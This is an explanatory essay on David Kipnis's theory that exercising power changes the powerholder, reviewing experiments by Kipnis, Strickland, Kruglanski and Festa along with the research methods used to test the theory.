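# The metamorphic effects of power: what experiments show about how command changes the person who holds it

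## What are the metamorphic effects of power, and how is power studied?

The metamorphic effects of power are changes in a person's beliefs, feelings and conduct that follow from successfully controlling other people. The American psychologist David Kipnis named them in the 1970s. He claimed that people who get others to obey come to think less of them, keep them at a distance and think better of themselves. He expected this of supervisors and spouses as much as of dictators.

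Kipnis's reasoning depends on attribution, a judgment about what caused someone's behaviour. In *Leadership style and leader perceptions of subordinate attributes* (1991), Ronald Festa, who tested the theory for a doctorate, repeats one of Kipnis's examples. A manager who insists on obedience and gets it will reasonably conclude that the order produced the work, while one who states a wish and sincerely leaves the decision to the employee is more likely to credit the employee. The employee does the same job in both cases, but the manager who gave the order sees the work as their own achievement and values the employee less. Kipnis offered only a guess about why people look down on someone for being under control. He suggested that Western people prize free will and feel some contempt for anyone who seems not to be in charge of himself.

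Festa lists six predictions that Kipnis drew from this. The powerholder (the person with the control) will try to influence the target (the person under it) more often, take credit for the target's work, value the target less, want more social distance, gain self-esteem, and rate his own effectiveness above the target's. Some of these predictions could hold while others fail.

People suspected that power changes those who hold it long before psychologists studied the question. The best-known statement of this suspicion comes from the English historian Lord Acton: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He wrote it on 5 April 1887 in a letter to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman and historian of the papacy, preserved in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton thought Creighton had treated the medieval popes too leniently over the Inquisition. He rejected what he took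 to be Creighton's rule, that historians should judge popes and kings more favourably than other men, and argued that any presumption should be against holders of power and should grow with the power they held.

In the next, less famous sentence of the letter, Acton wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence without authority, and that authority makes matters worse. So he believed that office corrupts people, but also that eminent people are mostly bad before they hold office. Psychologists who want to know whether power changes people have to separate these two claims, and most of the methods described below exist for that purpose.

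### Power, status, sense of power and personal control

Overbeck (2010), in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, traces definitions of power from Hobbes and Locke to modern sociology and concludes that no discipline has settled on one. Social psychologists mostly define power as asymmetric control over outcomes or resources that matter to another person, partly because an experimenter can assign that control in a laboratory.

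Under that definition, the outcome has to matter to the other person. In an example of Overbeck's, senior professors decide who gets a permanent post, but they have little power over a junior colleague who cares mainly about painting. The control must also be unequal. In real organisations, each side often has some control over the other, since a manager's pay may depend on how well the staff perform, but many experiments set up the extreme case in which one side depends entirely on the other.

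Having power also differs from using it. French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, defined power as the most influence a person could exert over another, whether or not he exerts it, and distinguished among its sources, including the ability to reward and the ability to punish. The difference between having and using power matters for Kipnis because his theory concerns people who have successfully controlled others. An experiment that only makes people feel powerful, with nobody to command, leaves out the step that Kipnis thought changed them for the worse.

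Power is easy to confuse with status, sense of power and personal control. Status is the respect a person receives from others. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, treat it as the second foundation of rank in organisations, alongside control over resources. Sense of power is a person's own report of how much influence they usually have over others. Personal control is the feeling of directing one's own life. Overbeck traces the underlying contrast to an old distinction between "power over" other people and the "power to" act.

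A clerk in a town planning office can have any mixture of the four. Suppose she decides whether a family may build an extension. She has power over the family because they need her signature and she needs nothing from them. Her status is low, because the applicants think her a petty official and her colleagues regard her job as a dead end. Her sense of power is also low. She reports on a questionnaire that people seldom do what she wants, since she sees herself as applying the rules and nobody at home listens to her. But her personal control is high, because she chose her hours, has paid off her flat and can retire when she likes. A researcher who measured only one of these and called it "power" would describe her as powerful or powerless depending on which one it was.

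Jobs that carry power but little respect are common. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, give the examples of airport security staff and the clerks who approve expense claims.

### What researchers count as corruption

Acton's examples of corruption were murder and persecution, such as Elizabeth I asking a gaoler to kill Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III ordering the destruction of a clan. Psychologists cannot study such acts in a laboratory, so they measure several milder outcomes.

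| Outcome | What a researcher typically records |
|---|---|
| Lower ratings of others (devaluation) | The score a powerholder gives a target's work, ability or worth, compared with what the same performance would otherwise earn |
| Distance | Willingness to meet the target socially |
| Reduced compassion | Feelings or bodily reactions on hearing of another person's suffering |
| Instrumental perception, also called objectification | How far a person's usefulness governs the powerholder's interest in them |
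| Aggression | Humiliating demands on a partner, or a person's own account of insulting others |
| Selfish allocation | How a powerholder divides money or unpleasant work with someone else |
| Cheating | False reports of a result that bring the participant more money |

Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another. A hospital manager may feel for every patient on the ward and still give the worst shifts to the newest staff. Someone who pads an expense claim may be generous in judging subordinates. The outcomes also differ in moral weight. A surgeon who picks a theatre nurse purely for skill sees the nurse instrumentally, but few people would object.

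Researchers must take particular care when measuring devaluation, because a low rating may be deserved. They have to hold the quality of the work constant or control what the powerholder believes about it. Festa took the second approach, having 131 leaders each direct two subordinates in a problem-solving task and then giving every group invented feedback that its performance was low, average or high.

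Much research on power has little to do with corruption. The outcomes in Overbeck's survey include attention, emotion, readiness to act and appetite for risk. She notes that the findings are often inconsistent, as one would expect when both the outcome and the meaning of "power" vary between studies.

### Three ways of studying power

In a role manipulation, the experimenter randomly assigns participants a powerful or powerless part in a task. Fast and colleagues told 213 students that each would work with an unseen fellow student in a virtual consulting firm. Each participant chose, from a list of ten, the activities the partner had to do to enter a draw for $50. Some were harmless, such as telling a joke, and others were degrading, such as barking like a dog. The partner could do nothing in return to participants in the powerful role, but could strike the names of those in the less powerful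 role from the draw. The researchers separately varied status by describing the participant's job as one that students admired or looked down on, then counted the degrading activities each participant picked. The method gives participants a target and a decision with consequences, but the role is new to them and lasts perhaps an hour.

In a recall manipulation, participants write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then do another task while the memory is fresh. In *From power to action*, Galinsky et al. (2003) took up Kipnis's word "metamorphic" and assumed that most people experience power at one time or another. Recall studies depend on something like that assumption, since a participant with no such memory has nothing to write about. The method is cheap, needs no partner, and draws on real events, but those events differ between participants.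 One may remember running a school play, while another remembers dismissing an employee.

Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) combined methods across several experiments in *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity*. In one, participants took high- or low-power positions and interacted. In another, the researchers exposed participants to words associated with high power, low power or neither. A third used recall and added a control condition. Such neutral groups matter because, if an experiment compares only the powerful with the powerless, a difference between them could come entirely from the effects of powerlessness.

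Researchers use questionnaires and surveys to study people who already hold power, such as managers, officials and parents. These methods can capture chronic power, which a person has held and exercised for months or years and which an experimenter can't create in a single session. But they rely heavily on what people are willing to report about themselves. Field observation can supplement them. *Studies in Social Power*, a collection that Dorwin Cartwright edited in 1959, included an interview survey of three professional groups and systematic observation in two summer camps, as well as laboratory experiments. But the book also contains a complaint that psychologists' usual tools and participants were poorly suited to studying the "harder" aspects of power. Researchers still disagree about how well brief experimental manipulations stand in for years of command.

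### Random assignment, effect size, replication and demand effects

Suppose a survey found that prison governors were more callous than librarians. The job might have hardened them, but callous people might also be more likely to apply or to win promotion. The same problem arises within a single relationship. People who use harsh tactics on someone may come to think poorly of that person as a result, or, as Festa points out, they may have chosen the tactics because they already thought poorly of that person. A survey can adjust only for the traits the researcher thought to measure.

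Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets power. If coin tosses determine which students become supervisors and which become ordinary workers, the two groups will, on average, start out equally callous, equally ambitious and alike in every other trait, including those nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would explain is an effect of the role. The limitation is that these experiments show what power does to people who receive it by chance, which is not how Acton's popes and kings came to office.

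Whether an effect exists is one matter and how big it is another. A common measure of effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If ordinary participants give a worker 5.5 out of 7 on average, powerholders give the same worker 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. The two groups would still overlap heavily. If scores followed a bell curve, about 69 per cent of ordinary participants would rate the worker above the powerholders' average, compared with 50 per cent if power made no difference. Surveys more often report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so measures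 with a correlation of 0.2 share 4 per cent of their variation.

Effect size differs from statistical significance. Researchers usually call a difference significant when one at least as large would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. In a small sample, only a large observed difference meets that standard. With 28 participants in two equal groups, the size of Kipnis's first experiment in 1972, the difference must be at least roughly 0.78 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.3, most such experiments would find no significant difference, and the few that did would overestimate the effect, putting it at more than twice its true size.

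For this reason, a single striking result is weak evidence until others have repeated the study, preferably with more people. A close replication keeps the procedure and changes only the participants, while a looser one tests the same idea with a different task. Even a close replication involves choices. In the undergraduate thesis *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, MacLellan (2013) set out to repeat the 1972 experiment with modern means of communication. MacLellan recruited students of international development as well as business students, in case business students were unusually inclined to use power. These changes were sensible, but when a modified study gets a different result, nobody can be certain whether the original result was a fluke or the changes made the difference.

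A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. Research on power is vulnerable to this because nearly everyone has heard that power corrupts. Festa instructed his leaders to behave either autocratically or democratically and then had them evaluate their subordinates. Leaders who had just played the autocrat may have kept playing the role when they filled in the form. Experimenters try to limit the problem by using cover stories and outcome tasks that look unrelated to power, and by asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Guessing can also bias results in the opposite direction, because a participant who suspects that the study is about tyranny may rate the worker more kindly than he believes the work deserves.

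## What did Kipnis find when he gave supervisors control over workers?

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), Kipnis remarked that psychologists had done very little research on how power affects its holder's view of himself and of the people below him. To study this, he set up a simulated business in which 28 students each supervised four workers who were supposedly in another building but did not exist. Kipnis fixed the workers' output in advance, so no order, promise or threat from a supervisor could change it. Festa notes that all four workers exceeded the company's minimum standard.

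Kipnis gave half of the students the institutional power to raise or cut a worker's pay, transfer him or fire him. The other half had only the title of supervisor and their own ability to persuade. Because Kipnis had invented good workers for everyone, worse staff in one group could not explain a difference between the two groups' ratings.

Festa describes the students as third- and fourth-year undergraduates, while MacLellan calls them MBA students. The abstract of Kipnis's paper contradicts MacLellan, so this report uses Festa's description. The difference matters somewhat because MacLellan's worry about business students rests partly on a 1973 study in which MBA students scored higher than working managers on a test of Machiavellianism, the inclination to manipulate people. That result is weaker evidence about undergraduates. Still, both halves of Kipnis's sample studied business, so an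 inclination to manipulate could limit how far his findings apply to other people, but it would not explain why the two halves differed.

### What the supervisors did and thought

By MacLellan's account, supervisors with institutional powers relied on persuasion alone in 32 of their 198 attempts to influence workers, or 16 per cent. They used their powers in the rest, even though all four workers were beating the standard. Supervisors without these powers relied on persuasion in every attempt because they had nothing else.

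If the groups were equal in size, the 198 attempts came from 14 people, so a few supervisors who used their powers constantly could account for much of that figure. Kipnis had also just told these students what powers they had, so they may have used them because they thought he expected it (a demand effect).

The supervisors then rated the workers' ability and value to the company, and said whether they would rehire them or recommend them for promotion. Supervisors with powers gave significantly lower ratings than those without. Among those with powers, the ones who had tried more often to influence the workers also tended to rate the workers' worth lower. The workers cannot have provoked the extra attempts by performing badly. But the supervisors chose how often to intervene, and a student with a low opinion of people in general might both intervene more and give lower ratings. So this link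 is only a correlation, unlike the difference between the groups.

Kipnis measured social distance by asking whether the supervisor would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke. Of the supervisors with powers, 35 per cent said yes, against 79 per cent of those without, or 5 people against 11 in groups of 14. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about 5 per cent of such experiments, which is the usual limit for significance. If one more supervisor with powers had said yes, the result would have been well short of significant.

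The supervisors also explained why the workers had worked. Those without powers were nearly three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation, whereas those with powers tended to credit something external, such as pay. Kipnis wrote that the students without power saw their workers as "free agents, whose efforts originated in the workers' own motivations to achieve". Both explanations were wrong because the workers did not exist, but which one the supervisors tended to give depended on whether Kipnis had given them powers.

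Kipnis expected supervisors with powers to gain self-esteem, but their self-esteem did not differ from that of the other supervisors. According to Festa, the experiment confirmed all his other predictions. This result fits the theory poorly, because someone who takes credit for other people's good work should think better of himself. Perhaps one session in charge of four strangers is too little to change a person's opinion of himself. MacLellan cites a 2007 paper by Wojciszke and Struzynska-Kujalowicz that did link greater power to higher self-esteem, so Kipnis may still be right that power raises it.

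The experiment also doesn't show whether having power or using it lowered the supervisors' opinion of their workers, because supervisors who were given powers nearly always used them. Supervisors who intervened more often gave lower ratings, which suggests that use matters, as Kipnis believed, but for the reason just given this doesn't settle the question.

### From an order to a low opinion

Kipnis set out his explanation at length in a book, *The Powerholders* (1976), and refined it in later papers. It is a chain in which each step is supposed to cause the next:

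1. The powerholder uses a strong tactic, such as a flat order, a threat or a promised reward, that leaves the target little choice.
2. The target complies.
3. The powerholder attributes the compliance to the order and not to anything in the target.
4. Believing that the target did not act freely, the powerholder devalues the target's work, ability or worth.
5. The powerholder wants less to do with the target.

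Suppose Rosa and Imran pack parcels in the same warehouse. Their supervisor tells Rosa that she will lose her bonus unless she packs 60 an hour. He tells Imran that 60 an hour would be a great help, but leaves the pace to him. Both pack 60. The supervisor attributes Rosa's output to his threat and Imran's to Imran himself. When a better job comes up, he recommends Imran, and he also sits with Imran at lunch.

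The third step is partly sound reasoning. Say that half of all packers are diligent, and that diligent packers reach 60 however the supervisor speaks to them. Lazy packers reach it nine times in ten under threat but only three times in ten when the supervisor merely asks. The chance that a packer who reached 60 is diligent is then:

Rosa, ordered: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.53

Imran, asked: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.77

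A perfectly logical supervisor would therefore think better of Imran than of Rosa, although their output is identical. His estimate of Rosa would still rise slightly, from 0.50 that morning to 0.53. But the tactic he chose prevents her from proving herself, and if he forgets that he chose it, he will attribute the lack of proof to her rather than to his tactic.

The 1972 ratings are hard to interpret because Kipnis had no neutral group, such as students who only read the production figures. Power may have lowered some supervisors' opinion of their workers, or having to rely on persuasion may have raised the opinion of the others. The difference counts as devaluation either way. But Kipnis suspected something worse than withheld credit. He wrote of contempt, and later described powerholders moving from gratitude towards indifference and arrogance. The ratings alone do not show any of these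 changes.

An experiment Lloyd Strickland published in 1958, well before Kipnis had a theory, gives better evidence for the attribution step. As Festa describes it, male undergraduates each supervised two men doing dull arithmetic, for a cash bonus that depended on the pair's total output. These workers were fictitious too. The supervisor could check output through production slips and electric signals, and could reprimand or punish a man who fell short. Strickland had the supervisor monitor one worker on nine of the ten trials and the other on only two. He then told the supervisor that both had produced the same amount, and let him choose whom to watch from then on.

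The supervisors trusted the heavily watched worker less and chose to keep watching him more. Strickland had picked that worker at random, so his own qualities can't explain the distrust. Differences in temperament between supervisors can't explain it either, because each supervisor judged both workers. The supervisors apparently reasoned that the heavily watched worker had worked because he was watched, while the other had worked of his own accord.

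Arie Kruglanski saw in 1970 that this was not the only possible explanation, and compared three. The supervisor might be rationally drawing the conclusion that the evidence allows. He might be rationalising, because he had treated a man with suspicion and now needed to believe the man deserved it. Or he might consider how the man probably felt, expect a closely watched worker to be hostile, and dislike him in advance.

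Kruglanski ran two experiments to test the three explanations against each other. In one, participants read a description of Strickland's set-up and guessed how the supervisor would respond. Kruglanski varied whether the supervisor could reward or punish, whether the workers knew about the unequal watching, and what dealings the supervisor expected to have with them afterwards. In the other, participants acted as supervisors, and it was unclear how the two workers' results compared. A rational supervisor should trust the lightly watched man more only if he knows the man did at least as well as his colleague. By Festa's account, the results supported only the rational explanation. For instance, supervisors who could only give rewards also trusted the lightly watched worker more, although they had no harsh treatment to excuse.

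This supports Kipnis's third step, but it makes the powerholder look less corrupt than his title suggested. Kruglanski's evidence suggests that supervisors distrust the people they control because they draw a fairly sensible inference from a situation someone else has rigged.

The last step, from devaluing workers to keeping a distance from them, has the weakest support. A student who has just threatened to fire somebody may turn down a coffee with that person out of embarrassment, without thinking any less of them. Kruglanski's participants expected a closely watched worker to like the supervisor less when the supervisor could punish than when he could reward. If Kipnis's supervisors also expected resentment, that alone could explain why they were reluctant to meet the workers.

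Kipnis also thought that the process reinforces itself. In a 1987 article he wrote that people who have come to see themselves as in control may be reluctant to share power, even if they dislike dominating anyone, because they "genuinely believe that target persons are incapable of participating in the democratic process". Festa points out that such leaders credit their own supervision when subordinates do well and blame the subordinates' laziness or incompetence when they do badly. Festa also cites a 1981 review by Gary Yukl, a specialist on leadership, which found that leaders usually respond to poor work with closer supervision and more criticism. If Kipnis was right, that response would give leaders even less reason to credit their staff when the work improved.

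John McFillen's 1978 experiment suggests a limit to these findings. His participants, again male undergraduates, each supervised four fictitious workers, two of whom succeeded at their task and two of whom failed. Some supervisors could only reward, some could only penalise and some could do both. The kind of power they had made no systematic difference to how they saw the workers, but the workers' performance did. Supervisors also watched the failing workers for longer. Every supervisor had some power, so the experiment does not test Kipnis's claim that power lowers ratings, and McFillen noted that actually using power might still change opinions. But the results suggest that supervisors pay considerable attention to performance when good and bad work are easy to tell apart.

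### The paper-aeroplane experiment

In 1981, Kipnis and three colleagues, Schmidt, Price and Stitt, tested this chain of effects with real workers in the room. In each group, a randomly chosen undergraduate led five others in making paper aeroplanes on a production line. The researchers randomly assigned each leader to be authoritarian or democratic, with written instructions on how to behave. Afterwards, leaders and workers filled in questionnaires about how controlling the leader had been. The leaders also judged how far their workers had motivated themselves and how well they had performed.

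Democratic leaders might give better evaluations because their groups do better work. The researchers called this the performance-evaluation model. Their alternative, the power-usage model, applies the chain described above to democratic leaders. A democratic leader uses gentler tactics, concludes that the workers are motivating themselves, and so rates them well, even if they make no more aeroplanes than other groups.

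They used path analysis to choose between the models. This statistical method compares proposed sequences of causes to find which best fits the correlations among several measures. Festa reports the main correlations. In the table, an authoritarian assigned style is scored higher.

| Pair of measures | Correlation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned style and the group's output | 0.04 | No |
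| Controlling tactics used and belief that workers motivated themselves | −0.36 | Yes |
| Belief that workers motivated themselves and evaluation of workers | 0.65 | Yes |
| Controlling tactics used and evaluation of workers | −0.31 | Yes |
| Assigned style and belief that workers motivated themselves | −0.16 | No |
| Assigned style and evaluation of workers | −0.14 | No |

The performance-evaluation model fails at its first step, because democratic groups did not make noticeably more aeroplanes. The power-usage model fits the data better. The strongest correlation by far, 0.65, is between a leader's evaluation of the workers and the belief that they had motivated themselves. Controlling tactics correlated with that belief at −0.36. If the tactics lowered evaluations only by weakening the belief, their correlation with evaluations should be the product of these two figures, or about −0.23.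 It was actually −0.31, so the belief could account for about three-quarters of the association. The researchers concluded that, when performance is average or better, leaders rate workers well because they believe them to be self-motivated.

But the correlations fit equally well if a low opinion of the workers' motivation came first and led to both more orders and worse evaluations. The expected correlation between tactics and evaluations is still −0.36 × 0.65. Path analysis can rule out a sequence that fits the correlations badly, but it cannot show which of two sequences is right when both fit identically.

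The random assignment, which was meant to test cause and effect, did not support Kipnis. Leaders told to be authoritarian gave their workers slightly lower evaluations and credited them with slightly less motivation, but neither difference was significant. Only the tactics that leaders actually used, as they and their workers reported them, predicted the ratings, and the leaders had partly chosen those tactics themselves.

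Festa offers several explanations. Many leaders may have played their assigned parts badly, so that the two groups hardly differed in how much control they exercised. The experiment would then be too weak a test to refute the theory. Alternatively, bossy students told to be democratic may have given orders anyway, and bossy people may have low opinions of their subordinates from the start. Or leaders may have exercised less control when they could see that their workers were capable. If either of the last two explanations is right, the effect of using power on the leader accounts for little or none of the correlation between tactics and ratings.

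The experiment also doesn't show how leaders judge failure, because nearly all of the groups performed satisfactorily. The researchers guessed that leaders would blame failure on their workers' attitude, but they had no data on this. Leaders also had few differences in output on which to base their ratings, which made it harder for the experiment to support the performance-evaluation model.

### When the effects should be strongest

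Kipnis wrote the 1987 article largely to warn his fellow psychologists about behavioural technology, by which he meant tested techniques for getting people to do what they would not ordinarily do. Psychologists had been developing such techniques for decades and had mostly asked whether they worked on the target. He wanted them to ask how using the techniques affected the user, including psychologists themselves.

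Kipnis expected metamorphic effects to be most likely when people routinely use a technique as part of a systematic programme to change someone's behaviour, when nobody tries to evaluate whether it works, when the target has not consented or does not know about it, and when it is designed to reduce the target's control over his own behaviour.

Each condition makes it easier to think "I caused that". Routine use gives a person frequent occasions to think it. Without any evaluation, nothing contradicts the thought, and the supervisors in 1972 were in this position. Had one of them withheld pay rises from two of the four workers and compared the results, he would have found that the rises did nothing. Consent matters because a patient who agrees to a treatment and works at it clearly shares credit for the outcome, whereas the therapist can take all the credit if the patient is unaware of the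 treatment. The last condition separates a course that teaches a nervous speaker to calm himself from a ward where patients earn privileges by behaving as the staff wish. The speaker ends up visibly managing alone, while the patients' good behaviour can always be explained by the staff's rewards.

Kipnis drew these conditions from the research available to him. Neither of his experiments was designed to test them one by one, and it would be wrong to read them as requirements. The imaginary workers in the 1972 experiment would have known that a supervisor was offering them money or threatening to fire them, so low ratings did not require secrecy.

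In *Unanticipated consequences of using behavior technology*, Kipnis (1993) collected field and laboratory studies on leadership training, attitude change, psychotherapy and the routinisation of work. He argued that in all these areas, behaviour technology makes the people it is used on seem less autonomous, and that its users then evaluate them less favourably, though no one intends this.

### Machines, surveillance and colonists

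By then Kipnis had extended the theory from techniques to machines. In *Technology and Power* (1989, copyright 1990), he asked how the extra power that technology provides changes the people who control it. He got the idea from David Howarth's history of Tahiti, which describes how European explorers and traders used Western technology, almost casually, to destroy the Tahitians' civilisation. The Europeans' behaviour reminded Kipnis of the husbands, wives and businessmen in his earlier book. He looked for the same changes in managers, psychologists, physicians and colonists, with chapters on medical technology, routinised work and the technology of coercion.

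In the workplace, the argument is that a craftsman who decides how to make a chair gets the credit if it is good. If the owner breaks the job into forty fixed motions and buys a machine to set the pace, the chair may be just as good, but the owner will credit the system. The worker at the machine is now in a similar position to Rosa in the warehouse, except that nobody has to give orders because the machine controls the work all day.

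Surveillance fits the argument even better. Brian Martin picked out this part of the book in a 1992 review for the anarchist paper Freedom. He wrote that equipment for watching or coercing people obviously controls them, but that it also changes the person using it whenever it creates the impression, true or not, that the people being controlled lack autonomy. Strickland's production slips and electric signals were a crude version of such equipment. His supervisors came to distrust a randomly chosen man after watching him closely, and they kept watching him when they no longer had to. The experiment supports extending the theory to surveillance, although the supervisors were students and the workers were invented.

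The colonists are much weaker evidence that power changes people. Nobody assigned explorers to Tahiti at random, and many of them may have despised the islanders before they landed. Their technology could have let them act on that contempt without causing any of it. Kipnis identified a real resemblance between traders and domineering managers, but it cannot show that power caused the behaviour in both.

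Martin's summary also overstates how consistent the findings were. He reported that Kipnis's studies of couples, managers and Shakespeare's characters always gave the same result. But the students in the 1972 study gained no self-esteem, and in the 1981 study the assigned style of leadership had no significant effect on how leaders rated their workers.

According to Martin, Kipnis thought the usual proposals for dealing with power, and with the technology that reinforces it, would fail because they don't account for how power changes the people who hold it.

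## Did Kipnis's findings hold in homes, workplaces and later repetitions?

The supervisors in Kipnis's simulated business dealt for a single session with workers who did not exist. To study power in real relationships, which often last for years, Kipnis, Castell, Gergen and Mauch (1976), in *Metamorphic Effects of Power*, carried out field studies of dating and married couples and of housewives who employed maids.

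### Couples, housewives and maids

According to Festa, people who used strong tactics on their partners had more control over the couple's decisions, expressed less affection and evaluated their partners less favourably. The last two results fit Kipnis's theory, because an unfavourable evaluation is a form of devaluation and showing less affection is about as close to social distance as a couple living together can get. Festa also counts the study of housewives as support. He describes the couples' results as significant but doesn't give their size, and in a sample of 100 people a correlation as small as 0.2 is significant.

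These results could also mean that the low opinion leads to the harsh tactics. A wife who believes that her husband is hopeless with money will probably tell him what to do with it instead of asking, and giving the order need not lower her opinion of him further. Or the relationship may be failing, so that both partners shout more, show less affection and think worse of each other.

Another problem is that some maids really do work badly. Suppose that 100 housewives each employ a maid and that half of the maids are careless. The housewives give strict orders to 35 of the 50 careless maids but to only 15 of the 50 careful ones, and ask the rest politely. Every housewife then rates her maid honestly, giving 3 out of 7 for careless work and 5 for careful work. The maids under orders average 3.6 and the others 4.4. A survey would show that housewives who give orders think less of their maids,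 although giving orders changed no one's opinion. Kipnis avoided this problem in 1972 by giving every supervisor the same fictitious workers, but researchers can't do that when they study real maids or husbands.

Claiming too much credit is not unique to powerful people either. Festa describes a 1979 study in which Ross and Sicoly separately asked husbands and wives how responsible each spouse was for twenty activities in their life together. On the whole, people saw their own contribution as greater than their spouse's, which cannot be true of both partners. They also remembered more of their own contributions than of their spouse's. So if a domineering husband takes the credit for a well-run household, that alone does not show that dominating his wife changed him. A researcher would have to show that he claims more credit than husbands in equal marriages do.

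The field studies show that the pattern extends beyond students and strangers. It would have counted against the theory if domineering spouses had thought better of their partners than other spouses did. But the results fit equally well with the reverse explanation, that a low opinion of a partner leads to harsh tactics. Following couples from their first months together would be a better test because it could show which came first.

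### Nurses and managers

Brief, Aldag and Russell (1979), in *An Analysis of Power in a Work Setting*, looked for the same effects among 77 nurses. They found greater social distance but generally not the other changes Kipnis had predicted. MacLellan cites their study for cases in which powerholders attributed subordinates' efforts to authoritarian supervision, so there was at least one partial exception.

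The missing effects are only weak evidence against Kipnis. If the true correlation between power and devaluation were 0.2, a study of 77 people would probably fail to detect it. The social distance could also have other explanations. A nurse who draws up the rota and may have to discipline a colleague has practical reasons not to befriend her, whatever she thinks of the colleague's work.

Other workplace research tests only parts of Kipnis's explanation. MacLellan reports that in a 1980 study, Kipnis, Schmidt and Wilkinson found that people relied on rational argument most with their superiors, less with co-workers and least with subordinates. This supports the idea that people use stronger tactics when they have the power to. MacLellan goes too far in reading it as confirmation that people will abuse powers given to them arbitrarily, since a manager who gives a subordinate an order without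 arguing for it may just be saving time.

A 1985 experiment by Gioia and Sims fits the theory less well. As Festa describes it, experienced middle managers each did a role play with five MBA students as their subordinates, and then everyone explained the subordinates' performance. The managers held the subordinates more responsible for it than the subordinates held themselves. The gap was much wider when the performance was poor, so a good part of it was blame. But Kipnis's theory suggests that managers should credit good work to their own supervision, and these managers showed no special tendency to do that. Gioia and Sims did not vary how much power the managers had or how harshly they used it, so they did not test the theory directly.

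### Festa's autocrats and democrats

Festa wanted to determine the direction of causation by experiment. He recruited 393 psychology undergraduates during their classes and randomly chose 131 of them as leaders, each with two subordinates of the same sex. Most earlier experiments had used only men, but 243 of his participants were women.

Each group had fifteen minutes to work out the order in which six baseball teams had finished a season. They did this by adding up columns of batting statistics and applying a page of clues, which required no knowledge of baseball. The leader was not allowed to do any of the arithmetic. Festa told half the leaders to make every decision alone, give orders and interrupt subordinates who offered opinions. He told the rest to consult their subordinates before deciding anything and to give no orders. As a cover story, he said he was studying how quickly leaders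 could adapt to an assigned style. At the end he pretended to mark the answers and told each group, at random, that it had placed one, three or all six teams correctly.

The table gives average ratings by the leaders, first by their assigned style and then by the score that Festa invented for their group.

| What the leader rated | Autocratic | Democratic | Told "one" | Told "three" | Told "six" |
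|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinates' performance (1 to 5) | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.36 | 3.42 | 3.94 |
| Own overall performance (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.79 |
| Who caused the result (1 = leader, 7 = subordinates) | 3.85 | 4.52 | 3.91 | 4.10 | 4.49 |

Autocratic leaders credited themselves with more influence on the result than democratic leaders did, and the difference was clearly significant. Kipnis would expect this, but Festa did not count it as support for the theory. A leader who makes all the decisions does have more influence on the outcome, so the autocratic leaders may have judged their own part correctly.

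The predicted devaluation of subordinates did not appear. Autocratic leaders rated their subordinates' performance slightly higher than democratic leaders did, though the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level. The two groups also gave subordinates similar ratings on fifteen personal attributes, such as competence, laziness and reliability. When Festa asked whether they would like to have lunch with a subordinate, become friends and so on, both groups averaged 2.43 on a five-point scale. Controlling others did not raise the leaders' self-esteem either. The autocrats rated their own overall performance a little higher, but this difference was not significant, and neither was the difference on a longer scale covering six aspects of their performance.

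This experiment had enough participants for its null result to be informative. Even on cautious assumptions, Festa's figures make it unlikely that autocratic leadership lowered the ratings of subordinates' performance by more than about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale.

The invented scores mattered far more. Leaders who heard that their group had placed all six teams correctly rated their subordinates 0.58 points higher than leaders who heard that it had placed only one. These scores had no correlation with how well the groups had done. The leaders had just watched their subordinates work, and their guesses before hearing the scores correlated at 0.40 with the real results, yet the invented scores still influenced their ratings. Festa concluded that leaders hold an implicit theory that successful groups consist of able and motivated people, and infer the members' qualities from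 the group's result. In a workplace, this could easily be mistaken for an effect of power. A boss whose department has had a bad year may rate everyone in it poorly, and would do so even if he had never given an order.

Leaders of supposedly successful groups tended to give their subordinates more of the credit, and leaders of supposedly failing groups took more of the responsibility themselves. This was the opposite of another prediction, that power makes leaders claim success and pass on the blame for failure. The pattern came mostly from the democratic leaders, as the autocratic leaders' answers hardly varied with the score.

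One result resembles Kipnis's. Leaders who said after the task that they had behaved more democratically rated their subordinates' personal attributes more highly, though the correlation was only 0.18. As in the 1981 paper-aeroplane experiment, the assigned style had no such effect, so it is again unclear whether the tactics or the opinion came first.

### How far Festa's result counts against Kipnis

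Festa varied how leaders behaved, not how much power they had. Leaders in both groups had the title, but none could change anyone's pay or dismiss anyone, so even the autocrats had hardly any power by the usual definition. The supervisors Kipnis compared in 1972 did differ in whether they had that control. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they would both be right if control over people's pay and jobs lowered leaders' opinions of them and bossy behaviour alone did not.

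However, this defence creates a problem for Kipnis, because his explanation starts with the tactics a person uses. If ordering people about lowers opinions of them only when there is a real threat or reward behind it, his theory is narrower than he made it sound when he applied it to spouses.

The autocrats may also have been less autocratic than they believed. Festa had leaders and subordinates describe the leader's behaviour on the same eight-item scale. The two styles differed by about two standard deviations in the leaders' reports, which is very large, but by only about half a standard deviation in the subordinates' reports. Subordinates did not know what to look for, and their answers were less consistent, so they probably missed some of the difference. But the leaders knew what Festa had asked of them and may have exaggerated how well they had done it. Because the subordinates noticed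 a difference, Festa was satisfied that the styles had differed. However, a moderate difference in behaviour is unlikely to produce a large change in opinion.

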